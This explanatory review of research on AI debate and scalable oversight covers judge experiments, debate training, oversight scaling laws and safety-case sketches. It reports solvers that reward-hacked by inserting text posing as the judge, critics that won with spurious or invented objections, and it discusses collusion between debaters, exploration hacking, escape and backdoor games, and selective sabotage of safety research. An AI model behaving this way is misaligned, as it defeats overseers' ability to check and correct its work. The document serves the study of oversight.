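The early results conflict, judging by the summaries in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard questions about a passage. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the passage. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation,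 and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

Whether the judge can see the source text explains much of the disagreement. If the text is hidden, each debater can quote the lines that help its case, and the judge learns facts that were otherwise unavailable. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the text is visible, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Hiding the text is a reasonable stand-in for a gap in ability between judge and debaters, and Irving and colleagues recommended something like it in 2018. But a person supervising a capable AI system can often see the whole program or research plan and still be unable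 to judge it.

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model that could see the problem and the solution then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultant could argue for its own solution, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in tests with assigned answers. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

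| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences are within the noise. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that showed signs of checking fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it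 makes sense that the critic would need to be better than the judge, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

Rebuttals did not help, since judges who saw only the critic's opening message did as well as judges who saw the whole exchange. In the three successful pairings, the two groups gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Without useful rebuttals, debate is close to the AI-written critiques that OpenAI had already tried. The ledger argument needs ten rounds, so this experiment does not test the long exchanges that, in theory, extend debate to harder questions.

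People may respond differently from AI judges. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with five conditions and 507 human judgements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then saw arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A vote among several people who had seen the debate, weighted by their confidence, reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

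Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different question on the same topic as the debate they had read. They answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), and the plausible range of 49% to 67% includes chance. People asked about the debated question itself were right 57.6% of the time, but the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

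Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from debate. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges true or false beliefs in advance and had them confer in panels. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority. In panels of different models, judges in an incorrect minority gave up their answer more often. The performance of AI judges matters because people cannot judge every debate in a large training run, and Irving and colleagues expected models to stand in for them most of the time.

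We can learn little about obfuscated arguments from these experiments. Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple, and Elasky and colleagues say that the problem does not directly apply to their format. In the 2025 discussion with Barnes, Irving said that experiments since the original work on obfuscation had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper debates with well-trained human judges, and wanted success to require that the judge reach the right answer very reliably, not just that debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

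## How far can developers rely on these methods in 2026?

The original debate proposal requires training the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Elasky, Carro and their colleagues measured how debate changes a judge's verdict, but they did not do this training. Training is a harder test because it makes any trick that fools the judge more common.

### Training on the verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this test at Google DeepMind. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger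 one. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

In the debate version, a critic read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The solver and critic were the same model with different instructions. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge saw only the solution, as in ordinary RLAIF. A further run rewarded the solver for matching the correct answers, to estimate how well it could do.

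| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain was only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak and the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. This matters because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and would not know when to stop.

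Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Solvers that faced a critic did not use these tricks late in training, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

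The critics behaved less well. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but they received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training they rarely conceded. Some of their objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early runs without a length limit, critics won almost every debate by persuading the judge with longer and longer attacks. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words fixed this, but may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

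Another of their experiments tested whether the judge is easy to persuade of the truth. They trained critics using the correct answers. The critics learned to say whether a solution was right, but they improved only slowly when their reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. Either would be a problem for debate, which needs honest arguments to win.

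The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words. Letting the solver answer the critic almost made up for this weakness, but the normal judge gained nothing from the extra round. This somewhat supports longer debates, though critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations and errors.

The difference between the two main versions may partly be due to slower training with debate. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. The experiment also included only three runs without a critic and four with one. Competition mathematics has definite answers, unlike most of the work for which developers would need debate.

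Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at about the same time. In that experiment, too, solvers became more accurate, but critics exploited the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that they used harder problems and more capable models. The model that Wells and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve and judge most of the mathematics problems in that experiment before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve.

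The two results are more similar than they appear. In both experiments, critics exploited the judge until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. Accuracy can rise even when a judge rejects too many solutions, as long as it is more likely to accept correct ones than wrong ones. But a developer could not rely on such a judge to check finished work, because it would reject many good solutions.

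It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. However, they cite a study by Gould and colleagues (2026) that imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the best. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

### What happens as the gap widens

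The judge at Google was only somewhat weaker than the solver. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well oversight would work with larger gaps in ability. It used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two ratings is converted into a chance of winning by the same formula as for reward model scores, but on a different scale. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. Each model had a rating for general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and further ratings for how well it oversaw others or evaded oversight in four games. In the debate game, a judge tried to pick the correct side. The other games involved finding a backdoor in a program, stopping an AI system from escaping a fictional company, and identifying the killer in the party game Mafia.

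Engels and colleagues then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Adding links makes the gap between neighbouring models smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every link, so the risk of failure builds up as it did in the tree of book summaries. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the backdoor game, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the total gap grew.

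One result for debate was encouraging: more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. These estimates extend straight lines fitted to older models, which had been instructed to play deceptive roles in simplified games. They are too rough to predict how often oversight of a real system would fail, but they give developers reason not to assume that a method tested on a small gap in ability will work on a large one.

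### What companies do now

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI systems that match or exceed highly skilled people at most non-physical work. They describe several sources of feedback already in use. When a program can check the answer, developers use the result as the reward, and otherwise they use RLHF or RLAIF.

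For work that people cannot judge, the plan relies on "amplified oversight", the company's name for scalable oversight. The aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system had picked out as faulty. Shah and colleagues intended to concentrate on debate, because its theory can be studied before superhuman systems exist and some experiments are possible with current models. The plan also includes monitoring and limits on what the system can access, in case training fails.

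This research agenda does not claim that debate already makes any model safe. Shah and colleagues thought the right safety argument for 2025 models was inability, meaning that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They warned that this argument might soon stop applying.

By 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expected each generation of AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual answers. One reason is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, debate works only if both sides try to win, and models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The plan is therefore to start with models that do not collude and use training to keep them that way.

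In July 2023 OpenAI publicly committed to this kind of work by setting up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

### What would a safety argument need?

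The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, stated in its 2025 alignment agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable for AI beyond human level. It chose to work first on honesty, partly because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm.

Hilton and Irving also contributed to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a detailed attempt to work out what debate would have to achieve. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model advises the staff but cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper before the company resets the datacentre. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

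A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the developer would have to show that the model has learned to play the debate game almost as well as possible, and that a model this good gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. The developer would also have to show that further training keeps the error rate low while the model is in use, and that errors at that rate cannot cause a disaster. The argument depends on several assumptions:

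- The model does not avoid strategies that would earn it a high reward. A model could protect a bad habit by never trying the better alternative, so that training never reinforced the alternative. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out.
- Debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate to prevent this, so it is useful only if enough of the relevant questions have stable arguments.
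- People, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to judge.
- A few bad decisions cannot do much damage. This requires a secure datacentre, questions that do not involve value judgements, and a model that is not extremely superhuman.

The last assumption has a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can correct the model. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

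ρ · k · √T

The limit on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so it is ten times lower after 10,000 decisions than after 100. This does not help if a single decision could be catastrophic, because ρ would then be enormous.

Even a low error rate can be harmful if a model can choose where to make its mistakes. If 0.1% of 10,000 research results are false, that is ten false results. Ten random mistakes might do little harm, but the model might put all ten in the work on AI safety. UK AISI acknowledges that failures under the model's control are the worst case, and says the field is far from able to make safety cases of this kind. Buhl and colleagues likewise do not think anyone can yet build a strong argument on their sketch.

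*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas much of the AI work tries to justify a system after developers have built it. The criticism matters less for the debate sketch, which is mainly meant to identify missing research.

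Some of that research has begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts whose answers can be checked. They report incentive problems even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

Irving left the institute in 2026 to help found Resolution, a nonprofit, with colleagues from its alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money is for more than debate; in its launch post, Resolution lists scalable oversight as one of five areas of interest, alongside learning theory, game theory and others. It says that all of its research bets could fail. It also points out that debate is useless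 if safe ways of playing exist but practical training cannot reach them, which is the problem Lechner and colleagues studied.

### Will good behaviour carry over?

In an interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June 2026, Irving said the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine character training, which tries to make a model generally good, with scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Irving thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human level.

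An example from around 2022 explains some of this distrust. DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but would write racist poems. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but thinks companies rely on this too much.

According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view when they both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic offers a related argument that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It supports this with tests of the new models and a review of their training, but lists possible sudden changes with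 scale among the limitations of its assessment.

Shah and colleagues agree with parts of both views. They assume that AI capabilities will not jump sharply as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, so developers can test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes. But they chose debate partly because they were more hopeful about improving the training signal than about controlling how models generalise from a poor one.

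Gradual progress helps only while someone can recognise a failure, and models could improve smoothly past the point where people can check their work. This is a good reason to accept Irving's claim that the companies lack a strong argument, but it is not evidence that their methods will fail.

Irving still sees promise in well-designed games between AI systems. He gave Reed the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote and would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber. A rival with the same skill could have pointed out the trick and pressed for a new rule. Irving thinks training could include this sort of opposition from the start.

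The case for the safety of mid-2026 models still depended heavily on their limited capabilities. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

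Models' limited capability offers only temporary protection. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
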